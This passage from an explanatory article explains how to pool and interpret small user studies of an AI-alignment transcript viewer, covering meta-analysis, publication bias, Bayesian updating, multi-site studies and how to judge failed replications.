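|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 to 11.9 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −2.9 to 6.9 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −2.9 to 4.9 | 0.250 |

Someone who counts significant results would find one success and two failures, and might conclude that the viewer doesn't save time. A meta-analysis combines the estimates instead. The usual method is an inverse-variance average, which gives precise studies more weight:

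average = (6 × 0.111 + 2 × 0.160 + 1 × 0.250) / (0.111 + 0.160 + 0.250) = 2.4 minutes

standard error = 1 / √(0.111 + 0.160 + 0.250) = 1.4 minutes

The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 5.1 minutes, which is narrower than the interval from any of the three studies. The viewer probably saves some time, but a saving of 6 minutes now looks unlikely.

The pooled average is meaningful only if the studies measured the same thing. If one team compared the viewer with raw logs and another with polished, searchable logs, the average would describe neither comparison. Each paper also has to report a difference and its standard error, or enough information to calculate them. According to *Crisis Ahead?*, meta-analyses of robot studies had to leave some out because such details were missing.

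### When the true saving differs between studies

The calculation above assumes that all three studies estimate a single true saving. In practice the engineers, tasks and target models differ, and the saving probably does too. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by assuming that true savings vary between studies with a standard deviation τ (tau). The weights become:

weight = 1 / (standard error² + τ²)

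If τ is 2 minutes, the average saving rises slightly to 2.6 minutes and the interval widens to between −1.0 and 6.2. A team lead may care more about the true saving in one new organisation than about the average, and that saving would probably fall between −2.7 and 7.9 minutes.

Researchers normally estimate τ from the data. The most common method gives zero here because the three results differ no more than expected by chance, so the random-effects answer is identical to the simple one. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the true savings are the same across studies, because three studies of this precision would give it nearly half the time even if τ were 2. It is better to show the result for several plausible values of τ than to report that the studies "showed no heterogeneity".

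### The studies that nobody published

Suppose two more teams tested the viewer and never wrote up their results. One found that the viewer saved no time, with a standard error of 2.5 minutes, and the other found that it added a minute, with a standard error of 2. Including them lowers the average saving from 2.4 minutes to 1.1, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.1.

This is publication bias, and adding more published studies doesn't correct it. In the earlier example of 100 teams with a true gain of 6 points, about 24 got significant results, and their estimates averaged 11 points. If only those 24 were published, pooling them would give an interval of roughly 9 to 13 points, which is much narrower than the interval from any one study but excludes the true gain of 6 points.

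Researchers often look for this bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its standard error. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. The three published studies fit this pattern, with savings of 6, 2 and 1 minutes as the standard error falls, but three points could easily produce it by chance. Random-effects weights can make the bias worse, because they give small studies a larger share of the average.

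A better remedy is to find the missing results. Someone pooling studies of alignment tools can search preregistrations for studies that were never published and write to their authors. Registered reports also help. A meta-analysis that covers only published papers and doesn't discuss what might be missing probably overstates the benefit.

### Starting from what earlier studies found

A meta-analysis happens only if someone decides to do it, and few people in HCI do. Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016), in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics*, searched a major computing library and found only 56 meta-analyses in HCI and related areas, three of them in the field's most prominent venues. They propose that each new study use Bayesian analysis to build on the last. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the effect before the new data, and uses the data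 to update it to a posterior. The posterior from one study can then be the prior for the next.

The table applies this to the three savings, first with no prior information and then with a sceptical prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

| After study | No prior information | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 (0.1 to 11.9) | 3.0 (−1.2 to 7.2) |
| 2 | 3.6 (−0.1 to 7.4) | 2.6 (−0.6 to 5.8) |
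| 3 | 2.4 (−0.3 to 5.1) | 2.0 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Without prior information, the final estimate is the same as the inverse-variance average, but readers get an updated estimate with every paper. The sceptical prior halves the first estimate, when there is little evidence, and matters less as data accumulate. The result also gives probabilities that are easy to use in a decision. With the sceptical prior, there is about a 94% chance the viewer saves some time and a 49% chance it saves more than 2 minutes.

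Kay and colleagues tested the idea by simulating series of four experiments on progress bars in online surveys. The true effect was 0.45 on a log-odds scale. With 20 people in each condition, the typical error in the fourth experiment's estimate was 0.66 on that scale when researchers analysed it alone and 0.36 when they built on the previous three. Most of this improvement came from using the earlier data, and an ordinary meta-analysis of all four experiments did about as well. In the first experiment, where only a cautious prior could help, the error fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56.

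Inflated early results make bad priors, and Bayesian updating can't correct for unpublished studies. In the simulations, every result reached the next researcher, whether or not it was significant. Suppose instead that the true saving is 1 minute, and that the 6-minute study was published because it was significant. A second team that observes a saving of 1 minute, with a standard error of 2, would combine it with the published result and report 2.5 minutes.

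Kay and colleagues recognise this problem. They want small studies published whether or not the interval includes zero, and they recommend sceptical priors for new techniques. The second team could also give the earlier study less weight. If it doubled the standard error of the 6-minute result, its combined estimate would be 1.5 minutes. The size of the discount is a judgement, so the team should report the combined estimate under more than one prior. It should also report the new study's result separately, because a later meta-analysis that used the combined estimates would count the first study twice.

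### One study at several sites

Teams can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on a study before anyone collects data. If four organisations each tested twelve engineers with the same transcripts and instructions, the standard error of the viewer's gain would fall from 4.3 points to about 2.2, provided the true gain was similar at each site. The teams would pool all four results, including any disappointing ones. Each site could also add transcripts from a different target model to test whether the gain extends beyond one model.

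Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020) ran a study of this kind with teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico, reported in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*. The teams shared documents on the hardware, the physical set-up and the analysis code. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that the results supported one hypothesis about how people share a task with a partner. The researchers couldn't test another at all three sites because two had lost data. A short rehearsal at every site, with a check that the files can be analysed, is an easy precaution against this.

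Larger projects are harder to start. IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes plans for a "Many Robots" project, whose organisers still needed to choose the studies and robots, attract enough sites, and give the original authors a reason to cooperate. They also warn against choosing studies because they are easy to run or likely to succeed.

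Alignment teams would have an advantage, because a transcript is much easier to send to another country than a robot. The main difficulty may be confidentiality, since companies may not want outsiders to see their agents' failures or their engineers' scores. Using invented transcripts would avoid revealing real failures, and each site could reduce the concern about scores by sharing them anonymously.

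### Reviewing that continues after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less formal way to collect evidence. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

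They call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and the system would track which claims depend on which evidence. They also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

For user studies, such a platform could hold the two unpublished results on the viewer, neither of which would justify a whole paper. It would help less with producing new results, because a user study needs engineers, while a volunteer can rerun many interpretability experiments on a computer. People may also post mainly when they are annoyed with a paper or want to defend it, which would create a new kind of selection. Lan and colleagues accept that the platform would be of little use without active participation, and say nobody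 should rely on the audit system until people have tested it in practice.

### When a small replication fails

Suppose a second team repeats the viewer study with twelve new engineers and finds a gain of 2 points instead of 10 (p = 0.65). The 95% interval for the new estimate, −7.5 to 11.5 points, includes the original estimate. The two estimates differ by 8 points, with an interval from about −5 to 21, so the studies don't clearly disagree, and saying that the result "failed to replicate" would overstate the difference between them.

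Conflicting p-values are normal in studies this small. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) shows this by simulating replications that all have the same true effect. If the viewer's true gain were exactly 10 points, each study of twelve engineers would have 56% power, and two such studies would disagree about significance 49% of the time.

Averaging the two studies gives a gain of 6 points, with an interval from about 0 to 12. Even this estimate may be too high if the first study attracted attention only because it was significant. The second result makes a gain of 10 points or more less plausible, but the data don't show that the viewer is useless.

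Whether a replication counts as successful also depends on the criterion. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) reports several success rates for the same hundred replications in psychology. Only 36% of the replications were significant, but 47% of the original effects fell inside the replication's confidence interval, and 68% of the effects were significant when the original and replication results were combined, assuming no bias in the originals.

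A replication can count as evidence against the viewer only if it is large enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. Planning around the 5-point minimum instead of the first study's 10 points requires 73 engineers. If the replication found no gain, its interval would run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, and the team could reasonably say the viewer isn't worth two days of training.

Even a convincing failure to replicate doesn't show that the first team did anything wrong. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) cites the argument that a healthy field should expect some findings not to replicate, partly because methods and populations change. The replicator can also be at fault. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an AI system built to replicate papers, failed in several cases where its developers were confident that the original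 result was sound.

Readers can judge a claimed failure to replicate by checking whether the new interval excludes the original estimate and whether it excludes the smallest gain that would matter. If it excludes neither, the replication is inconclusive.
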